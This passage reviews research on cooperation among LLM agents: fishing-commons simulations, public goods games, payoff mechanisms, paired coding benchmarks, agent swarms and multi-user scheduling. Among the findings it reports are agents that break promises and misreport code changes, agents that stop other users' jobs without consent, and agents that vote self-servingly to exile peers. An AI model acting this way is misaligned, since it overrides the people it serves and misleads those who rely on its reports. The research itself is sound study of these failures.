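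### What talk and one added sentence changed

Piatti and colleagues removed the group chat for the four models with the highest survival rates to measure its effect. Across the three stories, the share of individual catches above the sustainable level rose by about 22 percentage points. The average rise in the fishery alone was about 15 points, and GPT-4o's share went from under 1% to 32%.

Without talk, however, the lake didn't collapse any sooner. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o still lasted 12 months in every run, and the other two models lasted slightly longer than they had with it. Across all three stories, groups without talk survived about one month less, but that difference could be due to chance. Talk clearly restrained individual agents, but the evidence that it prevented collapse is weak. Copies of a capable model may fish at similar, tolerable levels because they make the same calculation,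 which would be an example of correlated behaviour.

Adding one sentence to each agent's memory had a larger effect. The sentence said that the fish population would shrink if everyone caught more than a stated number of tons, the current safe catch. It draws on universalization, the moral test of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Averaged over models and stories, groups survived four months longer. In the fishery, groups running Claude 3 Haiku and groups running the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 went from collapsing in the first month of every run to surviving every run.

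The sentence both raises the moral question and gives the number that answers it. The number alone may explain Claude 3 Haiku's improvement, because the model calculated the safe catch correctly in only 9% of 150 test problems, even with the hint that everyone catches the same amount. Llama 3 was right every time, but when it had to choose its own catch in similar problems, it picked a sustainable amount only 4% of the time. It could do the calculation but rarely applied it without the sentence. A version that asked the question without giving the number would show how much the moral test itself contributes.

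Piatti and colleagues also report that models better at forming beliefs about other agents sustain their resources for longer. But they test this ability by asking for the most that each fisherman can take without shrinking the stock. A model can answer correctly by halving the stock and dividing by five, without considering what anyone else intends. The correlation is therefore poor evidence that the successful groups relied on shared understanding.

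### Newer models and the effect of reasoning

More recent models still often deplete the fish stock. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) ran a version of the lake with eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each agent needs 7 tons a month and drops out if it cannot cover this from its catch and savings. A full lake can supply 50 tons a month and the group needs 35, yet only 21 of 40 groups reached the end without anyone starving. Several of the models were small and cheap, so the strongest current models might do better.

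Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do not reliably help. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested them in a public goods game, where agents pay into a common pool instead of taking from one. Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds without talking. Each receives 20 tokens a round and decides how many to contribute. The program multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally. If all seven share one pool, an agent gets back only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of each token it contributes. Each agent therefore earns the most by keeping everything, although each would earn 32 tokens if everyone gave 20.

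In every round, agents can also join a group whose members may reward or punish each other. A member spends one token to either reward another member by adding one to their total or punish them by removing three.

| Players | Average contribution | Share giving 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | not reported | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
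| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 0.22 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |

The reasoning models contributed less than most of the others, and o1-mini's output often justified giving nothing as the way to maximise its own payoff. But o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning settings, though the figure for the high setting comes from a single run. The two models compared, o1-mini and Llama, also differ in much more than reasoning.

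In fishing experiments, by contrast, reasoning seems to help groups survive. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), groups of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, often lasted the full 50 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o groups usually lasted about 30. Rehm shrank the lake until it could no longer feed all five agents. Under those conditions, switching on extended reasoning raised the share of groups that avoided starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%.

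Reasoning plausibly pushes agents towards whatever the payoffs favour. When contributors get back less than a quarter of each token they contribute, careful calculation leads them to free-ride. Agents that share a lake can also work out that they will have no income once the fish are gone.

### Four ways to make cooperation pay

If capable agents act to maximise their own payoffs, a designer can try to change what cooperation earns. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of doing this in four small games. The simplest game is the prisoner's dilemma, where two agents get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each agent therefore earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. The prompts told every agent to maximise its own points.

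With *repetition*, the same two agents can meet again. After each round there is an 80% chance of another, so a match lasts five rounds on average. Against a partner that cooperates until the agent defects, and defects in every round after that, an agent averages 2 × 5 = 10 points if it always cooperates and 3 + 4 × 1 = 7 if it defects from the start.

*Reputation* gives agents a new partner each round and shows them that partner's record. In one version, they also see the records of the partner's earlier partners.

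A *mediator* is a program that plays for any agent that delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can read. It might cooperate if both agents delegate, and defect on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. Delegating is then safe, and an agent gains nothing by refusing in order to exploit the other.

A *contract* moves points between players. Suppose each defector must give the other player 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 3 − 2 = 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0. Cooperation becomes the better choice whatever the other player does. In the experiment, the agents proposed mediators and contracts and voted on which to use.

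The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. In the last column, models that earned more gradually replaced those that earned less.

| Mechanism | Six models mixed equally | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.23 | not tested |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not tested |
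| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With no mechanism, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash (with or without reasoning) nearly always defected. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated. These results reveal little about the models' dispositions, because defecting was the correct answer to their instruction.

Mediators worked well for most of the newer models. Claude and both versions of Gemini earned about 0.86 on the same scale and GPT-5.2 earned 0.76, but GPT-4o, which often failed to delegate, earned 0.24. Scores varied more under contracts. Gemini without reasoning earned 1.14, which is possible because contracts transfer points, while Claude, which Tewolde and colleagues describe as sometimes too generous in this setting, earned 0.56. Selection raises the averages partly by removing models like GPT-4o, so the averages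 in the last column reflect fewer weak players as well as better behaviour.

Reputation did badly, even though Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can sustain cooperation among rational players. In two of the games, the models other than Gemini defected in 50–100% of first rounds, before anyone had a record. Agents then defected 80–100% of the time against partners who had recently defected, so early defections led to more. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) reports that a reputation system prevented cooperation from collapsing. In that system, reputations also affect which agents stay connected, whereas CoopEval assigns partners at random. Losing partners may be a stronger penalty than carrying a bad record to new ones.

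Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms, because an agent that expects all others to defect and reject any contract has no reason to act differently. A mechanism makes cooperation possible for self-interested agents, but they must still expect each other to cooperate.

### Rewards, punishments and laws

People in the public goods game relied mainly on punishment, while all the language models preferred rewards. Llama 3.3 agents matched human contributions using rewards, but their groups contained no free-riders, so the result doesn't show that rewards would stop free-riding. An agent that contributes nothing loses only one token when it misses a reward, but three each time it is punished. Rewards also don't increase the group's total, since the recipient gains exactly what the giver pays.

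Rehm went further and let the agents make binding laws. The agents proposed laws as short computer programs, tested them and voted on them. A law could limit catches, fine offenders, move savings between agents or exile a member. With a healthy lake, the share of groups that avoided starvation rose from 52.5% to 75%. After correction for the study's six comparisons, however, a difference this large could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.21).

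When the lake shrank, its sustainable yield fell to 28 tons, but the five agents needed 35, so fishing alone could not support them. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) uses a planner's calculation to check whether a group could have sustained its resource. Laws barely helped, and only one group in 40 avoided starvation. When groups had a reserve of 100 units that the agents could vote to share out, 11 in 40 avoided starvation, and ten of those kept all five members. With extended reasoning, 11 groups also avoided starvation, but all of them removed at least one member.

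### Newcomers and later generations

Piatti and colleagues tested whether a working arrangement survives when a selfish agent joins. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle on a way of fishing before a fifth arrived. The researchers prompted the newcomer to want only money, break rules and not care whether any fish remained. The fish stock survived in all five runs, but the catches became less equal. In one run, the newcomer took a large first catch and then cut back after the others talked to it.

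The norm survived, but the newcomer could be persuaded, which made the test easier. The residents' prompt also told them to care about their village, unlike the original groups' prompt. In the pasture and river stories, where GPT-4o was already unreliable, every group with a selfish newcomer collapsed.

Curvo and colleagues mixed different models in a group instead of prompting one agent to be selfish. In groups of one GPT-4o-mini agent and four DeepSeek-V3 agents, the GPT-4o-mini agent overfished at first, then lowered its catch after the agents talked. The DeepSeek agents fished less when the lake needed to recover, and the lake lasted the full year in every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents and three DeepSeek agents, it survived in only one of three runs. Groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent failed to sustain the lake, lasting less than four months on average. The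 number of overfishing agents a group's norm can withstand therefore depends on how quickly the other agents compensate, as well as on whether the overfishing agents respond to discussion.

Norms can also pass from one generation of agents to the next. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), agents play a game of giving, the richer half survives, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Cooperation grew over the generations among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents but not among GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash agents. Copying successful agents spreads cooperation only if cooperators succeed, which depends on how the rest of the group treats them.

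A newcomer to the lake can work out the 10-ton limit without learning from the residents. *NormGym* (2026) prevents this by giving a simulated community an arbitrary hidden rule, such as a ban on entering a certain place. A newcomer has to infer the rule from how others behave and which acts they publicly punish.

### Norms that agents state and norms that they keep

Researchers who study artificial agents often say that a norm has emerged once a set share of the group behaves alike. Anagnou and Salge found thresholds from 35% to 100%. Five agents that each catch 10 tons would meet any of these thresholds, even if each had only calculated its own best catch and would take more as soon as doing so benefited it. Promises in a group chat aren't conclusive evidence of a norm either. In Curvo and colleagues' mixed groups, a GPT-4o-mini agent that had caught 20 tons offered to keep to 10 "if everyone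 else does the same". Its later restraint is consistent with a norm, but also with a calculation that the lake would otherwise run out of fish.

In CoopEval, the same models cooperated under a contract and defected without one. They mostly explained their choices by their own payoffs and almost never by social norms, so their cooperation depends on the contract staying in place.

In Rehm's votes, agents abandoned rules that would harm them. They often drafted general laws for removing members, then saw a preview of whom each law would remove. Qwen 3.5 122B agents voted for their own bill 85% of the time if it removed someone else, and 3% of the time if it removed them. Seven of the eight models leaned the same way. Agents also opposed removals for reasons other than self-interest. In a controlled replay, one removal law won approval 8% of the time when the preview named the victim and 55%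 when the removal would happen later. Showing voters the full program didn't close the gap, although most described the removal in their own words. Agents that accept a rule in general may still refuse to apply it to a named member.

A direct test at the lake would let the agents agree on 10 tons each and then hide the individual catches. GovSim already has a setting that withholds the mayor's report. If Luke took 20 tons, the stock would start the next month at 80 instead of 100, so the others would know that someone had broken the agreement but not who. An agent that still caught 10 tons would be giving up extra fish to keep the norm, while one that caught more only when its name was hidden would have been following the norm to avoid blame.

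## Coding agents that work on one program

At the lake, an agent could gain by taking more than its share. Programmers adding features to the same program usually have no such temptation, because each only wants their own feature to work. When AI agents do this job and their work does not fit together, the failure is usually miscoordination rather than conflict.

Programmers who share a program usually edit separate copies, or branches, and merge them later. A tool such as Git can combine changes to different lines automatically. If two branches change the same lines in different ways, it reports a merge conflict, which someone has to resolve. Other failures appear only when the program runs. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents, one of which changed a function to open several files at once while the other kept writing code for a single file name. After the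 merge, the program treated the whole list of files as one name and could not find the file.

### How CooperBench tests a pair

CooperBench contains 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. The researchers wrote small features for each library, with tests for every feature, and checked that one combined program could pass all the tests. Each task assigns two of these features to two agents. A typical feature changes about 50 lines, mostly in a single file. The features are compatible, but in 77% of tasks the researchers' own separate solutions conflict. A run has four steps:

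1. Each agent starts with the same code on its own machine and sees only the description of its own feature.
2. Both agents work at the same time, with up to 100 actions each. They can message each other whenever they like, and a message appears in the partner's next prompt.
3. A program merges the two results. If an ordinary merge does not yield working code, the program tries keeping both sides of each conflict, and then calls a small language model that can tidy up trivial conflicts.
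4. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features.

For comparison, a single agent built both features alone.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6% | 5% |

With every model, pairs of agents did worse than one agent working alone, even though each member of a pair had half as much to build. After adjusting for difficulty, Khatua and colleagues estimate that the models lost 41% of their solo performance when working in pairs. Models that were better at coding did not reliably lose less. MiniMax-M2 lost more than half, while the weaker Qwen3-Coder lost 37%.

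Larger groups did worse still. On 46 of the tasks, the success rate fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. Some decline is unavoidable if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. But if each agent independently had an 83% chance of success, which would explain the result for two, groups of three would succeed 57% of the time and groups of four 47%. The actual decline was steeper, so the agents probably interfered with each other more as the group grew.

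### What the messages changed

The agents spent between 3% and 20% of their steps on messages, depending on the model. Khatua and colleagues also ran the tasks with messaging turned off to measure its effect. Messaging significantly reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models, but it did not significantly raise the success rate of any model's pairs.

GPT-5's results show how both can be true. After an ordinary merge, 20% of GPT-5 pairs passed all the tests when the agents could message each other, and 14% when they could not. Once the merge tools had resolved the simple conflicts, 28% passed in both cases, so the messages had mostly prevented conflicts that the tools could fix afterwards.

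Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that the agents confused where to edit the code with what the edits needed to do. An agent that announces it will change lines 68 to 84 helps its partner avoid those lines, but the partner may still not know what the new code will need from the rest of the program. The experiment's instructions probably encouraged this confusion. The agents were asked for exact line numbers and warned repeatedly about merge conflicts, but were told almost nothing about how the two features should work together.

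### Why the pairs failed

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand and sorted them by cause:

- **Wrong expectations (42%).** One agent had clearly said what it was doing, but the other carried on as if that work did not exist.
- **Broken commitments (32%).** An agent did not do what it had promised.
- **Poor communication (26%).** An agent left a question unanswered, for example, or did not explain its plans.

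These shares correspond to 21, 16 and 13 runs, and sorting them required judgement, so the ranking is only a rough guide.

In one failed exchange, two agents each had to add a data type to the same file. Agent A was adding a pattern to recognise GUIDs, a kind of long identifier, including the curly braces that can surround them. Agent B was adding a pattern for another kind of code. A warned B, partly in capitals, that adding the section header and A's type to B's branch would cause a merge conflict. B replied that it would add the complete section, with the header and both types. B's version of A's pattern lacked the curly braces. The merge kept B's version, and the tests for A's feature failed.

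B had received a clear warning, and its reply showed that it knew what A was building. It may have been trying to help by making the same change, since Git can merge two identical changes without a conflict. But this would work only if B's copy matched A's exactly, and B could not see A's branch.

Separate branches also make promises hard to check. In another run, an agent reported that it had added two parameters to a piece of code, but the merged program contained only one of them. Its partner could not find this out before the merge. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents should paste the relevant code into their messages so that a partner can check it.

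Some pairs coordinated well. In one, an agent proposed two complete ways to divide the work, specifying who would add each piece, and asked its partner to choose. The partner picked the first, so neither had to guess what the other would do, but exchanges like this were rare.

### Telling poor coordination from lack of skill

A pair can also fail because one agent is unable to build its feature. In the October 2026 version of their study, Khatua and colleagues accounted for this by looking only at tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone. The best models still failed on about half of them. Pairs of human developers under the same constraints solved nine tasks in ten, compared with three in ten for the agents. Two workers can therefore split the tasks without much loss if they coordinate.

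*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses tests to separate the two kinds of failure. If an agent's code fails its own tests, the agent lacked the skill for its part. If both agents' code passes separately but every way of merging it fails, the problem is coordination. In the harder of the two sets of tasks, both features require changes to the same code. Simply combining two correct solutions always fails in this set, so someone has to design a version that serves both purposes.

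On these tasks, one Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both requests succeeded 62% of the time, while two agents working at once, neither aware of the other, succeeded 16% of the time. Lack of skill explained 92% of the single agent's failures across both sets. In 58% of the parallel agents' failures on the harder set, both halves passed their own tests. When the researchers let the agents use the tests to correct their code, the single agent reached 98% but the pair only 38%, which suggests that lack of skill did not cause most of the gap.

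A message channel helped little. The pairs succeeded on 20% to 32% of the harder tasks, depending on the channel's form. The agents usually discussed the right piece of code, but unlike the agents in CooperBench, they had to check for messages themselves. They left about a third of the messages unread and read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit.

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap outside programming. It tested 32 models on small mazes. In the paired version, two copies of a model each saw a map with half the cells hidden and had to agree on every move. In another version, a single agent got both half-maps, which tested whether it could combine the information by itself. Nearly all the models did reliably worse in pairs than alone.

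One pair failed because the first agent gave positions as row then column, while the second gave them as column then row. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) look the same in either system, so neither agent noticed the mismatch. The first agent also misreported one of its hidden cells as open. The two ended up explicitly agreeing that an open cell was a wall and that a wall was open, without a shared understanding of what they had agreed to.

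Models that defined their terms at the start did better. OpenAI's o3 began by listing the contents of its map and explaining its coordinates, and pairs of o3 agents scored 0.88, where 1 means reaching the goal. Pairs of the weaker GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.39. Mixed pairs scored 0.77 when o3 sent the first message and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. A single opening message from o3 also substantially improved the results of two weak agents that then continued without it. Bringing o3 in later helped less, perhaps because it tended to imitate the vaguer style already in use.

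*The Specification Gap* (2026) found that splitting a coding task between agents lowered the scores of both a Claude Sonnet model and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by about 32 percentage points. These similar losses do not show that coordination is independent of skill. The two models performed almost equally well alone, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of a large difference in skill.

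More recent systems have also improved on the first CooperBench results. *Relic* (2026) gives 59% as the best published score for two equal partners, on the 469 pairs left after removing faulty ones, and 74% for a team with a lead agent. Relic, a way of organising agents into a lasting team, reached 79%. When every agent used Claude Opus 4.6, a single agent solved 26 of 47 tasks, an ordinary pair solved 13, and a pair using Relic solved 28. The difference between 26 and 28 could easily be chance, but the pair's organisation clearly mattered, since both pairs used the same model.

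### Dividing the work instead of coordinating it

Agents can avoid many of these problems by dividing a task into parts that do not depend on each other. When the parts do depend on each other, the agents have to coordinate so that their choices fit together. A large group can be good at dividing up independent work without being able to coordinate in this way.

Searching for security flaws in software is easy to divide among agents, because one agent missing a flaw does not spoil another's search. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own machine, and all had identical instructions and a shared forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, while agents working independently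 found 21.

This comparison greatly exaggerates the benefit of working together. The group used 27 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) and found about 10 flaws per million, while the independent agents used 6.5 million and found about 3 per million. The independent agents were also limited to the core directories of each project, but the group could search anywhere and found roughly half of its flaws elsewhere. In the core directories alone, the group found about 5 flaws per million tokens, and Anthropic judges the two methods comparable there. Even this figure is rough, because it includes tokens that the group used outside the core.

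The forum may still have helped. The agents built tools for themselves and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. But the experiment cannot separate the effect of the forum from the effect of letting agents choose where to look. A fairer test would give independent agents the same freedom and the same number of tokens.

### Swarms that built a game

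Anthropic's second experiment required much more coordination. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent again had its own machine and access to a forum, and all of them contributed to one code repository. In an early version, many agents gave their branches the same name.

Anthropic measured how the groups worked in two ways. The *merge rate* is the share of pull requests, or proposed changes, that the agents had merged into the main program by the end. *Code sharing* measures how far an agent works on files that others also write. If an agent wrote a share $w_f$ of file *f*, others wrote $1-w_f$. The agent's score averages this second quantity over its files, giving more weight to files where it wrote a larger share:

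$$S = \frac{\sum_f w_f(1-w_f)}{\sum_f w_f}.$$

An agent that wrote all of one file and a fifth of another scores (0 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 1.2, or about 0.13, while one that wrote a fifth of each of two files scores 0.8. Anthropic reports each group's median score.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked on the same files but merged few of their changes, and their merge rates fell steeply as the groups grew. In the groups of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively and left most of them unfinished. Their changes often conflicted, and when they did, the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high merge rate and relatively high code sharing, though sharing was low for every model.

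A high merge rate alone is therefore poor evidence that agents can coordinate. Keeping to separate files is often sensible, and human programmers do it too, but the files still have to work together. The merge rate is also a weak indicator of quality, since every group produced a bad game, with a confusing interface and a pace unsuited to human players.

Anthropic tried to improve results by organising the groups differently. It told some agents to form teams with set roles, such as core programming, art direction and play-testing. In other groups, one agent acted as chief executive and assigned work to the rest. Neither approach made much difference compared with simply telling the agents to form teams. Teams with a lead agent did score better on CooperBench, so hierarchy may help on smaller tasks, where the lead has only one partner and two features to track.

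### Planning the order of work

Another option is to decide before the work starts which agent may change what. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) treats coordination as a scheduling problem. A planner assigns separate parts of the program to agents that run at the same time, and orders the merges so that an agent that changes an interface finishes before the agents that use it. If agents are instead warned only once their changes collide, they may already have built on the wrong version.

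Experiments by Mediratta and colleagues support planning the order in which agents work. When two Opus 4.8 agents took turns on the harder tasks, they succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 16% when they worked at the same time without knowing about each other, at about the same cost. The second agent could read the first one's finished code instead of having to predict it.

When the second agent could also see the history of its partner's edits, it overwrote them in 30% of hand-offs instead of 15%. It often seems to have mistaken those edits for failed attempts at its own task. Taking turns also becomes impractical in large groups, since the hundredth agent would have to wait for the other 99.

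Agents that work at the same time can instead agree on who owns the disputed code. When each agent also received its partner's full request, pairs that named an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for pairs that did not. Agents may find it easier to agree on an owner when the tasks are easier, so ownership might not explain the whole difference. In 15% of these conversations, one agent withdrew and the other did both tasks, which removes the need to coordinate but leaves only one agent working.

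### Larger tasks with connected parts

Many common tests of AI agents involve little coordination. *MAC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sampled 50 tasks from each of two widely used collections, GAIA and SWE-bench Verified, and found that 98% were a single job or a mostly fixed sequence of steps. Its own 48 business and software tasks each have three to ten substantial parts, most of which depend on each other. The paper tested four multi-agent systems and a single agent, using GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek-Flash without extended reasoning.

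No system fully solved more than three of the 48 tasks. The single agent solved only two with GPT-6 Luna and three with DeepSeek-Flash, so the low totals reflect how hard the tasks were for these models in this set-up rather than a failure of teamwork. The best multi-agent system, Meta-Team, achieved slightly more of the tasks' individual goals than the single agent (24% against 22% with DeepSeek-Flash), while the other three multi-agent systems achieved far fewer. Each system had one attempt per task, so small differences mean little.

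A closer look at nine business tasks found that when one part of Meta-Team's work depended on another, the results were consistent in 36% of cases and inconsistent in 9%. In the remaining 56%, a necessary piece was missing. Some missing pieces reflect a lack of skill, but others come from poor coordination. In a software task, one Meta-Team agent wrote code that relied on a component its partner had never built.

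The inconsistent cases resemble code merges that have no conflicts but produce a broken program. In one task from another system, agents allocated places at a market and planned inspections. Each set of records was internally consistent, but 39 of the 48 inspections did not match the allocations.

### Missing information and rules without an owner

Poor results can also have a cause that neither skill nor better teamwork can remove. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, proves that agents cannot guarantee a correct action if they lack the information that determines it. Let *C*(*x*) be the set of valid actions in situation *x*, and let *W*(*y*) be all the situations that would look like *y* to the agents. A guarantee is possible only if at least one action is valid in all of them:

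$$\bigcap_{x \in W(y)} C(x) \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for every view } y.$$

Heng tested this with a setting that several teams had changed, restored and changed again. When the last event was hidden, three different histories looked identical but required different answers. A model solved all 40 tasks when it could see that event. When it couldn't, it solved 12 to 17, close to the 13 expected from guessing, even with more reasoning, extra reviewers or a majority vote. Adding one sentence that stated the missing fact brought the score back to 40.

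Agents can pool what each of them knows by communicating, but they cannot recover a fact that none of them has seen. This limit does not explain most of the CooperBench failures, because the partner usually had the missing information and could have sent it.

Agents may also fail to coordinate when they have the information they need. In another of Heng's experiments, a planner, an executor and a verifier shared a budget of 20 command runs. Each had good reasons for its own runs, but together they went over the budget in all five trials, using about three times the limit. When the agents were shown a running count, four of five teams still went over. No team did when the software that ran the agents refused the twenty-first command.

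The last result follows from the design, and five trials are too few to show whether the running count helped a little. But the teams' average progress did not fall when the software enforced the limit, so at least some of the extra runs had been unnecessary. As at the lake, the agents shared a limited supply, although here all three were working toward the same result. Their combined use exceeded the limit, and letting the software refuse requests prevented this after information alone had mostly failed.

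## Agents that act for different people

The planner, executor and verifier in Heng's experiment overspent a shared budget even though they were working towards the same result. Many agents don't share a goal, because each works for a different person. Two researchers' agents may draw on one computing account, or several patients' agents may try to book the same appointment. The users' requests compete, but there is often room for compromise. If one researcher's job can wait until Friday and another's can't, the urgent job can run first, provided their agents find this out in time.

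Paliskara and colleagues built 77 scenarios of this kind, 74 of which form a benchmark called MAMUBench. They compared a coordinator, a single agent that receives every user's request, with teams in which each user has a separate agent. Agents could message each other in some teams but not in others, called silent teams. The table gives percentage scores for coordinators and for teams that could message.

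| Setting | What the score measures | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible plan | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Release queue | Value of program changes merged before a deadline, compared with the best possible plan | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | Urgent patients seen in time, with new appointments for anyone they displaced | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |
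| Group orders and bookings | Runs that honoured one user's explicit request | 88 | 44 | 75 | 37 |

Teams did worse than the coordinator on average in every setting, but they won some scenarios. In the computing-budget setting, Sonnet 5 teams won 5 of 25 scenarios and teams of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max won 7, while the Opus 5 team lost all 22 that had usable data. The clinic comparison probably favours the coordinator slightly, because the researchers kept only scenarios that a single Sonnet 5 agent could handle.

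### A budget that nobody manages

In one budget scenario, four researchers' jobs need 288 million tokens in total, but the night's budget is 100 million.

| User | Jobs | Tokens needed | What the user tells the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 40 | 72 million | They are evidence for Monday's launch decision, and every gap matters |
| Viktor | 10 | 54 million | They are for a paper, and the later ones add less |
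| Omar | 40 | 72 million | They are routine, so drop as many as necessary |
| Rosa | 2 | 90 million | Friday is fine |

A sensible plan would be to run all of Nadia's jobs and five of Viktor's, which takes 99 million tokens, and cancel the rest. But every job starts automatically within 25 minutes and needs about 15 hours. If no agent intervenes, the jobs together use 320,000 tokens a minute and exhaust the budget after about five hours, when most are only a third done. Unfinished jobs score nothing. Each hour that the unwanted jobs keep running uses enough tokens to complete seven of Nadia's.

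Any agent can cancel any job, so a single agent with all the information could prevent a bad outcome. But each agent in a team initially sees only its own user's message. Opus 5 teams reached 30% of the best possible value when their agents could message each other and 7% when they couldn't. Sonnet 5 teams reached 12% and 2%. Even with messages, the teams remained far behind the coordinator.

One reason is that a smaller share of agents took part as teams grew. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents (about 2.6 per team) tried to change at least one job, compared with 10% (about 1.6 per team) in teams of sixteen. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. The larger teams faced different scenarios, which may account for part of the decline. Across all runs, Paliskara and colleagues found that larger teams' lower scores were associated with less participation, later starts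 and, above all, more tokens used on jobs that never finished.

Agents that did act sometimes overrode their peers. GPT-5.6 and Qwen agents stopped other users' jobs without agreement or notice an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs where this happened usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. Opus 5's restraint may therefore lower its scores, because Rosa's jobs keep using up the budget unless Rosa's own agent stops them. A Claude model judged whether the owners had consented, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human ones.

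The researchers then added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. Some leads were the only agents able to change jobs, and others could only advise. Both kinds raised scores at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. With a further instruction to rank jobs strictly by value, led teams of four and eight users beat the coordinator. That comparison isn't fair, because the researchers asked every lead to put the budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, but asked the coordinator to "Do your best for everyone". No leaderless team received the lead's instruction either, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from having a lead and how much from clear priorities.

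### What a lead needs to know

The release queue helps separate the two. Four programmers each want a change merged before a release, but the machines that test the changes cannot check all four in time. In the hardest scenario, the tests take 130 minutes and the agents have 105, so the best plan is to drop the least important change. The table shows the value merged as a percentage of the best plan's value. The "order" is the release manager's ranking of the four changes.

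| What the researchers added to the team | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65 | 55 |
| A lead without guidance | 38 | 44 |
| The order | 97 | 67 |
| The order and a lead | 45 | 67 |
| The order and a rule that the last change drops out | 83 | 95 |
| The order, the rule and a lead | 95 | 96 |
| Coordinator, for comparison | 79 | 79 |

The rows that include the order are rough because they come from only four or five runs per model. Even so, a lead without guidance made things worse, while Opus 5 agents that knew the order did very well without a lead. The teams had mainly lacked a ranking that everyone accepted. Across the three release scenarios, they merged only 19–49% of pairs of changes in order of true value. The coordinator's order was correct for 97–100% of pairs, although nobody had told it the ranking. It had all four users' messages and could compare what each user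 stood to lose.

### Agents that have the facts and do not act

In the clinic, each caller has a separate agent, so teams have 17 to 52 agents. The calendar is already full, so to fit in an urgent patient, an agent has to move someone's routine appointment, find that person a new time and tell them.

One patient, Dennis, takes the blood thinner warfarin and phones to move next week's blood test. An hour later his daughter phones about her inhaler and mentions that an emergency dentist has put him on an antibiotic. According to his chart, he needs a blood test on the day he starts any medicine that interacts with warfarin, so he needs an appointment today. But different agents took the two calls. In half of the scenarios the facts are split between calls like this, and in the other half the patient gives them all in one call.

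| Model | Scattered: coordinator | Scattered: team | One call: coordinator | One call: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 84.6% | 70.2% | 83.3% | 71.1% |
| Sonnet 5 | 59.6% | 44.8% | 88.7% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 92.6% | 56.9% | 96.8% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 70.2% | 44.9% | 89.9% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 76.3% | 67.9% | 92.1% | 82.5% |

GPT-5.6-sol's team mostly struggled to get the facts to the right agent. It nearly matched the coordinator when patients gave every fact in one call, but did far worse than the coordinator when the facts were spread over several calls. Opus 5's team did about equally well either way, so something other than missing information limited it. When Opus 5 teams failed patients whose facts were spread out, some agent had all the facts by the end of the morning in 80% of cases, and the agent that last dealt with the patient had them all in 57%.

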